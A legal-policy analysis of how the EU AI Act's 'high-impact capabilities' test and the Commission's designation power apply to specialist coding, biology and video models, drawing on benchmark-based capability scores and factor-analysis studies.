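The Commission would have to publish a delegated act in the Official Journal, so it is fairly certain that none exists. A designated model should appear on the public list that Article 52(6) requires, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But if the Commission accepted a provider's rebuttal, there might be no public record of it, because the model would not be on the list and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons. The Commission could therefore already have excluded a specialist model without other providers knowing why.

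## Do capabilities rise together closely enough for one overall measure?

The single-capability and breadth readings give different results mainly for specialist models, which lead in one field and trail in the rest. How often the choice of reading matters therefore depends on how common such models are. If a model that leads in coding nearly always leads in science, law and languages too, the choice will rarely matter, and one overall score would serve both readings.

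Evidence about existing models can show how much depends on the choice of reading, and whether there is a single scale of capability on which to base the overall-score reading, though it cannot settle what Article 3(64) means.

### The score proposed for the Joint Research Centre

The most detailed attempt to build such a scale for the Act is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) wrote as external experts for the Joint Research Centre. It does not state the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

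They use principal components analysis, a standard way of summarising many scores with a few numbers. Suppose there are only two tests and we plot each model as a dot, with one test on each axis. If models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the dots lie close to a sloping line, and a model's position along that line is a good guide to both scores. If the scores are unrelated, the dots form a round cloud and no line summarises them.

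Principal components analysis finds the line along which the dots are most spread out, however many tests there are. A model's position on this line is its first principal component, which is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is its position on the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. Statisticians judge a component by its share of the total variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. For k standardised tests, with the same positive correlation r between every pair, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With two tests, the share is 90% if r is 0.8 and about 50% if r is close to zero.

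Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the scores of 33 language models on four tests:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks

They standardised each test by subtracting its average m and dividing by its spread s. A model's score is then the sum of p(x − m)/s over the four tests, where x is its result on a test and p is that test's weight in the first component. Multiplied out, with results written as fractions between 0 and 1, this becomes:

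Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, b on GPQA-diamond, c on MATH-level-5 and d on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results on it were closer together, so each percentage point counts for more. After standardisation, the four tests have almost equal weight.

A regulator would set the threshold by choosing a reference model on the border of the class. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which scores 0.99. The rounded multipliers above give 0.98, so a borderline case would need the exact ones. The paper leaves the actual choice of model to the enforcement authority, since it involves law and policy as well as statistics.

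To save providers the cost of running every test, they also propose cut-offs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is ruled out immediately. The rest must then score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that meet all three cut-offs take the remaining tests and get a total score. These percentages, too, are only illustrative.

### Three uneven profiles

The table applies the formula and cut-offs to three invented models. The second appears twice, with different coding results.

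| Invented model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Total | Meets the cut-offs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 60% | 38% | 50% | 100% | 0.68 | No | Out |
| Moderate all-rounder, perfect at coding | 66% | 42% | 60% | 100% | 1.20 | Yes | In |
| The same model with weaker coding | 66% | 42% | 60% | 85% | 0.90 | Yes | Out |
| Reasoning specialist with gaps in knowledge | 64% | 70% | 95% | 95% | 2.77 | No | Out |

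For the coding specialist, the calculation is 2.60 × 0.60 + 3.27 × 0.38 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 1.00 − 5.25 = 0.68, which is below 0.99 despite the perfect coding score. In practice nobody would calculate this total, because the first test would eliminate the model before it reached the coding tasks.

The second model shows that coding can still decide the result. Fifteen percentage points on HumanEval add about 0.30 to its total, enough to move it across the threshold. But a model must already be fairly good on the other tests. A model exactly at all three cut-offs would get only 0.76 with perfect coding, so it would need about seven more points on GPQA-diamond, or the equivalent on another test, to reach the threshold.

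The reasoning specialist's total would place it third among the 33 real models. It is still excluded because it missed the MMLU-Pro cut-off by one point, and higher scores elsewhere cannot make up for that.

The method therefore uses cut-offs to select models with reasonable knowledge, science and mathematics, then judges them by overall score, where strengths can offset weaknesses. On the single-capability reading, by contrast, the coding specialist would have high-impact capabilities if its perfect HumanEval result matched the leaders in coding. Hobbhahn and colleagues introduced the cut-offs to save money and do not argue that the Act requires breadth, so the cut-offs are weak evidence that it does.

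All nine models in their data that scored at or above GPT-4o's level also met every cut-off, so the filter and the total never conflicted. This suggests that the strongest models had no severe weaknesses on the first three tests. But nearly all of the 33 models were general language models, so the table could hardly have shown how the method treats truly specialised models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the results, either equally or with weights that reflect how important the authority considers each test. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8%, and the totals in the table stay on the same sides of the threshold. If coding counted for 40% and each of the others for 20%, the coding specialist would reach 69.6%, slightly above GPT-4o's 69.1%. It would still miss the cut-offs, but an authority worried about one field could raise its weight and lower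 the cut-offs until the method was close to a single-capability test.

The choice of tests can have a similar effect. The full basket they recommend adds parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test whether a model can repair software and carry out machine-learning projects. Three of the six tests would then involve writing code, so coding ability would count for much more than in the four-test example.

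Providers could also game a filter. A provider that wanted to keep a strong coding model out of the class could do so by scoring 64% on MMLU-Pro, without hiding the model's coding ability. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions to lower a model's score, and would let the authority's own results override the provider's. Providers also have a commercial reason to score well, though a poor result in general knowledge may not much embarrass a company that sells only a coding tool.

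By late 2026, the example was badly out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models, and they suggested OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as a more realistic reference model for July 2025. A model with 90% on every test would score 3.89 out of a possible 4.90, far above the threshold of 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months, so the outdated numbers don't count against the method itself. But anyone who applied the 0.99 threshold today would attribute high-impact capabilities to many models far behind the frontier.

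### The studies behind the method

The idea of extracting one general score comes mainly from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The paper analysed the results of 77 openly available models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in these results, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This gives some support to the Act's compute presumption, although families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

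Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the 97% in support of their proposal, but that figure is for three components and their formula uses only the first. In their own data, the first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance, so the formula leaves out almost a third. Some of that is error, because several test runs went wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, kept running out of tokens before it could answer. But some may be specialisation. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, the second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. A score built only from the first component therefore discards much of the information that would identify a coding specialist.

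Hobbhahn and colleagues also recalculated the ranking without each test in turn. Without HumanEval, a coding test, only about 3% of the pairs of models changed order. They reasonably treat this as a sign that the ranking is robust. It also means that HumanEval had little influence on the order of the models.

Two other early studies used factor analysis, a related technique that infers hidden abilities from the correlations between tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors were only moderately correlated (0.22 to 0.51). Models trained to follow instructions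 tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so improving one ability may weaken another. They acknowledge that the sample was small and the statistical fit poor.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that capabilities were more closely related. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and scores on every test were strongly related to it. They still needed a second factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

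The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models are tested and to collections of tests that cover too little. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. By the formula for equal correlations, 69% of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 with four tests, but about 0.68 with forty. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. All three studies describe models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

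### Is the general factor weakening?

Newer work still finds a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was closely related to it. The researchers see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

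Part of the agreement between tests comes from pooling models of different ages. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so the tests correlate even if models released in the same month have very different strengths. Article 3(64), however, compares a model with the leaders of its time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. In 19 models with results on five tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance before he subtracted the average improvement over time and 77% afterward.

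Krakauer also compared models from the same period. From March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the five tests. From April to September 2024, it explained 77%. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers turned to code-focused training, tools and longer reasoning. This is plausible, but there were only seven models in each period, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. For the period after September 2024, he had four models with results on the four tests he could use, and the first component explained 64% of the variance. He found signs of a second factor in that period but could not confirm it statistically.

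His most relevant result for coding specialists is the correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, both of which are in the formula proposed for the Joint Research Centre. If that figure were typical, we could infer almost nothing about a model's broad knowledge from excellent coding. But few models had results on both tests, and strong models bunch near the top of HumanEval, which lowers any correlation. The relationship is probably much closer across a wider range of models.

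Krakauer also argues that capabilities trade off against each other once the general factor is accounted for. After he removed the first component, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and the correlation between HumanEval (coding) and GPQA-diamond (hard science) was −0.68. The average is weak evidence of trade-offs, because removing the component produces an average of about −0.25 by itself. When five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. Individual pairs may still be informative, since the correlation between coding and hard science was more negative than this arithmetic requires.

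*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with human abilities in ten domains and finds a "jagged" profile, with long-term memory close to 0%. But a gap like this does not affect a comparison between leading models if they all share it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) suggests that such gaps are often shared. The systems it covers had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, but at different overall levels. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly all of them, and planning actions was among the weakest. When models differ mainly in overall level, the single-capability and breadth readings would usually agree about them.

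Creativity may be a partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures it in six domains for 83 models and finds that one factor explains 81.5% of the variance, so a model that is good at one creative task is usually good at others. The factor remains after the analysis controls for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so reasoning scores do not fully predict how creative a model is. A regulator that does not test creativity could therefore miss differences in models' creative ability.

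### What Epoch's index leaves out

The best-known overall score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The index gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one twenty points above should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. Models do not all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare models released years apart. The fixed formula for the Joint Research Centre cannot do this once its tests become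 too easy.

Epoch AI justifies using one number on the grounds that benchmarks tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. The last two figures are swapped later in the analysis, but the gap is small either way. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for tests that span many years of models, which is the problem Krakauer tried to correct.

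Some models can be specialists even when two abilities have a correlation of 0.73. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve. A model two standard deviations above average in coding, roughly the top 2%, will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in the other ability. But about one in six such models will be less than 0.8 standard deviations above average, a level that more than a fifth of all models reach. A single score can therefore be right about most models and still be wrong about a fair number of the best coders. The legal dispute is about those exceptions, so a high average correlation does not resolve it.

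In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, a general capability score, captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. A second, borderline significant component described models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. Epoch AI estimated the many missing results from models with similar scores, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

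The unevenness in that component was modest, and the Claude models were still strong generalists. Unevenness of this kind, like the leads that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 hold over each other on different tests, would seldom make the single-capability and overall-score readings produce different findings. That would require a much larger imbalance, which existing overall scores are poorly suited to detecting. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

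Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. If a coding model had a software index of 160 and a general index of 135, a regulator would use the 135 under the overall-score reading and the 160 under the single-capability reading. Publishing both indices would at least show the regulator that it had to choose between the two readings.

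The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cybersecurity index. A high general score may still predict hacking ability, but only because hacking ability correlates with other skills. That prediction would be least reliable for models trained mainly to find software flaws, and those are the models for which it matters most. Some models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but no general score because too few of their general test results are available. A regulator would have to order more tests before judging these models by an overall score.

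Letting strengths offset weaknesses has another problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on any scale of general capability depend on modelling assumptions, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. This matters a great deal when a regulator has to weigh a specialist's strengths against its weaknesses, though it matters little for ranking two models when one is better at everything. Epoch AI calls its own method "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

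### Why text models say little about video or biology

The correlations in these studies could have two different causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the cause is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. If the cause is contingent, the abilities are separate, and models are good at many things only because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

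If generality is deep, a company can hardly build a specialist model that leads in coding but is poor at reasoning. If it is contingent, the company can do so simply by training for only one ability. Most of the models in these studies were trained for many abilities, which may be partly why their scores rise together, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained for only one.

Video and biology models differ even more from the models in these samples. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping internet text and that their developers work towards the same well-known benchmarks. Both can make scores rise together. A model trained on protein sequences doesn't share that data or those benchmarks, so there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern.

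A correlation can also include only models that have results on both tests. A protein model that cannot read a question has no MMLU-Pro result, so researchers leave it out. If a regulator entered zeros for it, the formula for the Joint Research Centre would give −5.25, the same as for a model that could do nothing. That score would show only that the tests were unsuitable for the protein model. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly warn that adding coding tests would not help to assess "bio" capabilities.

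Even within one model, strength in text may not carry over to images. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten leading models puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Results on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In a separate test of spatial working memory, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a written description accompanied the picture, although the description added no information. However, the samples are tiny, and the models' combined score on all the new tests correlated closely with the standard average. These tests measure how well models understand still images, which is a different skill from generating video.

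Under the modality-by-modality reading, each kind of model would need its own score. A regulator could run many video generators through many video tests and check whether one component dominates there too. None of the studies above did this, so they don't show whether the video model with the most realistic motion is usually also the best at following a script or keeping a character's face consistent between shots.

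## Can the Commission designate a model that leads in only one domain?

A video or biology model that scores badly on general tests may still be classified as posing systemic risk, because the Commission can designate it by individual decision. Under Article 51(1)(b), the model needs "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. Those words do not expressly limit designation to models that perform well in every domain, and Annex XIII, which lists the criteria, specifically mentions biological sequences.

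A model must still meet the definition of a general-purpose model before the Commission can designate it. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate the protein model ESM3, but accept that the Commission would first have to treat ESM3 as general-purpose. One remedy they propose is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose.

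### From alert to decision

The Commission can start the designation procedure itself or act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel. *Article 90* gives the panel two grounds for an alert: reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4), on designation, cites only the risk ground. That ground suits specialist models because the panel can warn, for example, that a model helps people break into hospital networks without first comparing its other abilities with the frontier.

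The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) still requires a simple majority of the panel to support an alert. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission, so at least 31 experts must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, such as requesting information or evaluating the model, or to close the alert. Article 52 sets no deadline for the designation itself.

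The panel's experts took up their posts in June 2026, and in November they discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Most of these topics are kinds of harm, so a model that is dangerous in one field is more likely to attract the panel's attention than it would be if the panel used a general ranking. The panel also knows the case for overall scores, because one member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the proposal for the Joint Research Centre. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model yet, so there is no example of how it applies the criteria.

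A provider that later requests reassessment must give new reasons. For a specialist model, the most likely reason is that competing models have overtaken it. A provider that thinks the Commission misjudged its model from the start has no new reason, so it would presumably have to challenge the designation in the EU courts, as Amazon did with its designation under the Digital Services Act.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

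The table follows the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The second column is an assessment of which view each criterion favours.

| Criterion | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Breadth, slightly | Recital 98 treats size as a sign of generality |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Neither | A small but excellent set of protein data could count as much as a huge general one |
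| (c) Training compute | Neither | The total does not show what the model learned |
| (d) Modalities, thresholds for each modality, and specific types of input and output | Domain | The Commission must look at what kind of model it is |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including number of tasks and adaptability to new ones | Breadth | A specialist will usually do worse on both |
| (e) Autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Neither | A specialist can have all of these |
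| (f) Reach among business users | Neither | Popularity does not depend on breadth |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Neither | As for business users |

The Commission "shall take into account" these criteria, so it must consider them all, but a model does not have to satisfy each one. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". A specialized model's narrow range of tasks therefore counts against designation without ruling it out, and the Commission could decide that a high level of autonomy or a very large number of users matters more. The annex does not weight the criteria, which makes it flexible but also makes decisions hard for providers to predict.

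### Thresholds "for each modality"

Point (d) is the only place in the Act that mentions high-impact capabilities together with particular kinds of model. The Commission must consider the model's input and output modalities, such as text to text, text to image and multi-modality. It must also consider what the "state of the art" thresholds for high-impact capabilities are in each modality, and which type of data the model takes in or produces, with biological sequences as the Act's example.

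The annex seems to allow a threshold for biology. Its list of modalities is open, and a model that takes in and produces only protein sequences can't be compared in any other modality. A provider could argue that the annex envisages no such threshold because, strictly, it gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, not of a modality with its own threshold, but that distinction seems too fine.

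Because Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, its drafters must have thought that such a model could work with biological sequences. They may have been thinking of a language model that also reads DNA, so the example does not prove that a model limited to proteins can qualify as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues take the example as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is likely, although the words refer only to a kind of data.

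Point (d) is much less useful for designating a model that specialises in coding, because the threshold would be the one for language models. The Commission would have to rely mainly on the model's benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools under point (e), or on its number of users.

The Commission has not set any of these thresholds, and it is unclear what a threshold for a modality would measure. It could be an amount of compute, perhaps lower for protein models, or a score on a set of tests. "State of the art" might also refer to thresholds that researchers already accept, in which case the Commission could use them without adopting its own. But the overall scores that researchers have proposed for this purpose are for language models, so the Commission would have little to use for video or biology.

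The Commission has two powers it could use to set a threshold for video models. Under Article 51(3), it could add a video benchmark for identifying high-impact capabilities under point (a). If it attached a presumption to that benchmark, providers whose video models reached it would have to notify, going by the approach to notification in its Guidelines. Under Article 52(4), it can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria. A video threshold there would guide individual decisions but would not oblige any provider to notify.

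### Does point (d) affect the meaning of Article 3(64)?

Supporters of the modality-by-modality reading can rely on the annex's use of the defined term "high-impact capabilities". If each modality can have its own threshold for these capabilities, the definition in Article 3(64) must allow a comparison within each modality. The annex is also binding, unlike recital 111, which refers to "predictors of generality".

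One reply is that different thresholds can measure the same thing. A text model and a multimodal model might need different amounts of compute to reach the same general level of ability, just as doctors use slightly different cut-offs for a fever depending on where they take the temperature.

This reply works less well for image generators, which the annex also lists. Being very good at making pictures would not show that a model matches the leading language models in law or science. A threshold for text-to-image models makes sense only if they are compared at least partly with other image models. Point (d) therefore supports the modality-by-modality reading, although the argument rests on one clause in an annex that is not especially carefully drafted.

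The thresholds give hardly any support to the single-capability reading, because they are set for each modality, not for each capability. Text, for example, covers a great many capabilities, so a single threshold for text would be of little use if a lead in any one of them were enough for a high-impact capability finding.

Supporters of the breadth reading draw the opposite conclusion from the same clause. Annex XIII sets out criteria "for the purpose of determining" equivalence under point (b). These supporters argue that the legislators mentioned modalities and biological sequences there, rather than in point (a), because point (a) requires breadth and specialist models should be handled through designation.

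The weakness of this argument is that the annex also lists factors that plainly matter under point (a). Article 51(2) bases the presumption under point (a) on training compute, which is in Annex XIII(c), and point (a) itself mentions benchmarks, which are in Annex XIII(e). If listing a factor in the annex excluded it from point (a), neither could count there. The annex also refers to the number of tasks and to adaptability, which would be strange criteria for a route reserved for specialised models.

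Under the annex, the Commission can at least treat the kind of data a model works with as a reason for designating it, whatever Article 3(64) means.

### Would the single-capability reading make designation redundant?

Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect. Critics of the single-capability reading can also argue that it makes the Commission's designation power redundant for models that lead in only one domain, since those models would already be in the systemic-risk class.

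But point (b) would still cover models that lead in no domain. It applies to impact as well as capabilities, so the Commission could designate an ageing chatbot with millions of users. The presumption of high impact in Annex XIII(f), which starts at 10,000 business users, would often support such a designation. The Commission could also designate a model that is second-best at attacking computers, or one whose tools and autonomy let it do as much as a more capable model without them. And it could designate the all-rounder in the earlier table of invented scores, which was within two points of the best in every domain but led in none.

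The last example suggests a better objection, that point (b) would be left with the wrong models rather than too few. If designation complements the main rule, one would expect the main rule to cover the strongest general models. A supporter could soften this objection by treating a model as a match despite small differences, which would bring the all-rounder into point (a).

A narrower version of the redundancy argument concerns the modality thresholds in Annex XIII(d). If reaching the threshold for its modality were enough to give a protein model high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64), the model would already be in the class under point (a), and the threshold would seem to have no purpose in an annex about point (b). But the compute criterion in Annex XIII(c) overlaps with point (a) in a similar way. Models above 10^25 FLOP are already presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so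 the criterion matters mainly for models below that figure. A modality threshold could likewise help the Commission judge a model that falls just short of it but has very many users.

### What counts as equivalent?

Article 3(64) already covers capabilities that "match" those of the leading models. If "equivalent" meant the same as "match", the reference to capabilities in point (b) would add little beyond a formal decision. That reference could be meant to let the Commission settle doubtful cases, but Article 52(1) already lets it designate models that providers have failed to report. "Equivalent" more naturally means that the capabilities can differ in kind but matter as much. For example, a model's capabilities in virology could be equivalent if they were as consequential as the leading models' general capabilities.

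Recital 111 is worded slightly differently, which might make designation easier. It compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold, rather than with high-impact capabilities. The legislators probably assumed that the two standards were much the same. But a model can now exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be well behind the frontier, so the recital read literally would set a lower standard than the article. Because the article prevails over the recital, the Commission would be unwise to rely on the difference.

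The definition of systemic risk is a more serious obstacle. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and under Article 3(65) those risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. On the breadth reading, a model that leads in only one domain does not have high-impact capabilities. A provider could then cite the Commission's own reasoning in the Guidelines that a model without such capabilities does not present systemic risks.

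Hacker and colleagues trace the problem to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which concentrates on the most advanced models. Annex XIII offers broader criteria, but these remain tied to that definition. They would prefer the Act to define systemic risk independently of how advanced a model is, and to state separately which models the duties in Article 55 apply to.

However, if the definition excluded every model without high-impact capabilities, as the provider's argument implies, part of point (b) could never apply. Point (b) expressly covers an equivalent impact, which a model with enormous reach could have even if its abilities were ordinary and not high-impact on any reading. The Commission does not take its own reasoning that far either, since it reserves the option of designating a model after accepting a rebuttal. One way to reconcile the provisions is to treat equivalence as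 enough. If a specialist model raises the risk of a successful cyberattack to the same level as frontier models do, the risk is of the kind that Article 3(65) describes.

This obstacle does not arise on the single-capability reading, because a model that leads in only one domain already has high-impact capabilities. This favours that reading only slightly, since the same obstacle arises on any reading for models that could qualify only because of their reach.

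### Automatic duties or an individual decision

Whether a specialist model comes under point (a) or point (b) matters considerably in practice. The table compares the two routes, with starting dates taken from the European Commission's Guidelines.

| Question | High-impact capabilities, point (a) | Designation, point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | The provider, which must notify within two weeks | The Commission |
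| Is classification compulsory? | Yes, unless the provider proves an exception | No, the Commission "may" designate |
| When do the duties start? | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
| Who has to make the case? | The provider, if it contests classification | The Commission |
| Which models does it cover? | Every general-purpose model that meets the test | The model named in the decision |

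Designation is much fairer to a small developer, which has no extra obligations until the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission also has a reason not to designate models whose lead is harmless, because each decision takes staff time and must be defensible in court.

The drawback is that designation comes late. The Commission expects providers to notify it before training if they plan to cross the compute threshold. For designation, it has to assess capabilities that the model "has", which usually means waiting until the model exists and often until people are using it. If the provider has published the model's weights by then, anyone may already have a copy, and a duty to restrict access will achieve little.

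The Commission also designates models one at a time. If five companies release biology models of similar strength, it needs to make five decisions. Until the Commission has made all five, the first company designated bears costs that its remaining competitors avoid, and users who want fewer safeguards can switch to those competitors' models. The automatic route treats all five companies alike, provided they can tell whether their models meet the test.

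### The American threshold for biology

The United States once had an explicit rule of a kind that is only implicit in Annex XIII. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. NTI's *Risky Business* emphasises that this was three orders of magnitude below the general threshold. A protein model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded the American threshold for biology by a factor of ten, but it falls short of the European threshold by the same factor.

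The American rule depended only on what data a developer used and how much compute, both of which the developer knew before training began. It did not depend on generality or on a comparison with the frontier. But the rule was crude. It would have covered a large protein model useful only for designing washing powder enzymes, while applying the much higher general threshold to a language model that had learned virology from textbooks.

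The order appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on 1 November 2023, four weeks before the Spanish Presidency circulated its compromise text of the AI Act. It also called for a study of how AI, including generative models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks. The European negotiators had a recent example of a separate threshold for biology and could have copied it into Article 51, but the final Act mentions biological sequences only as a factor for the Commission to consider.

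This gives slight support to the view that the legislators wanted the Commission to judge such models individually. But the American threshold triggered reporting, whereas classification under the AI Act brings all the duties in Article 55. Legislators could easily have thought 10^23 too low a threshold for those duties without having any view on whether Article 3(64) requires breadth.

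## How would leading coding, biology and video models be classified?

Classifying a real model means deciding, in order, whether it is general-purpose, whether the compute presumption applies, whether it has high-impact capabilities on each reading of Article 3(64), and whether the Commission could designate it. For coding models, the result depends mostly on which reading of Article 3(64) is used. Biology models may not qualify as general-purpose. For video models, the main difficulty is finding something to compare them with.

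### Coding specialists

StarCoder 2, an open coding model from 2024 with 15 billion parameters, is probably a general-purpose model. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* estimates that StarCoder 2's training took 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP, almost four times the figure in the Commission's indicative criterion, and code counts as text. The exception for models that lack generality could still apply if StarCoder 2 can only continue a piece of code.

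The compute presumption does not apply to StarCoder 2, because its training compute is about a twenty-sixth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The model is also unlikely to have high-impact capabilities, however that term is interpreted. Meta's general model Llama 3.1, from the same year, took about 94 times as much compute, and the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of both. The Commission could in theory designate StarCoder 2 but would have no obvious reason to.

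The hypothetical coding model from the beginning is a harder case. It was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the presumption, and it codes as well as the best models. It is general-purpose if people can tell it in ordinary language what to build. It has high-impact capabilities on the single-capability reading but not on the overall-score or modality-by-modality reading, so unless the Commission designates it, its classification depends on which reading is correct.

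A company that wants such a model might start from an existing one instead of training from scratch. Brixi and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight general language model, at 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a company trains those weights further on code with another 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's approach to modified models, the company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 1.09 × 10^24 FLOP. It would fall just below that threshold and so would not become a provider, even if the resulting model wrote code as well as any in the world.

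DeepSeek is the provider of the original model, which never had the new ability. So on the single-capability reading, a model could have high-impact capabilities without anyone owing the duties for it. This is less of a problem on the overall-score reading, since a modest amount of further training on code is unlikely to lift a model to the frontier overall.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is also known for its work with software, but it is not a specialist model. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose frontier model and as the company's most capable system for coding and agentic tasks, according to a commentary on Mondaq. According to the commentary, the model's strength in cybersecurity comes from broader abilities, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find and fix its flaws.

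The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview is clearly general-purpose. Anthropic offers it only to selected partners, but the definition applies regardless of how a provider places a model on the market. Anthropic does not appear to have published the model's training compute, but training Llama 3.1 took 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and it would be surprising if a frontier model of 2026 had needed less than a third of that. The presumption therefore almost certainly applies.

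The readings also agree about Mythos Preview, at least as of April 2026, when it led at attacking networks and was among the most advanced models overall. A breadth test can therefore catch a model with dangerous cyber abilities if the model is also strong overall. This fits the European Commission's description of systemic risk on its overview page, which lists weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the dangers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

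But this is one model, and the commentary's explanation of its strength is an inference. Testing that explanation would require training a narrow model on software security and measuring how capable it became. If the explanation is right, dangerous narrow models will be rare in this field, and the choice between the readings will matter less for coding than it seems to.

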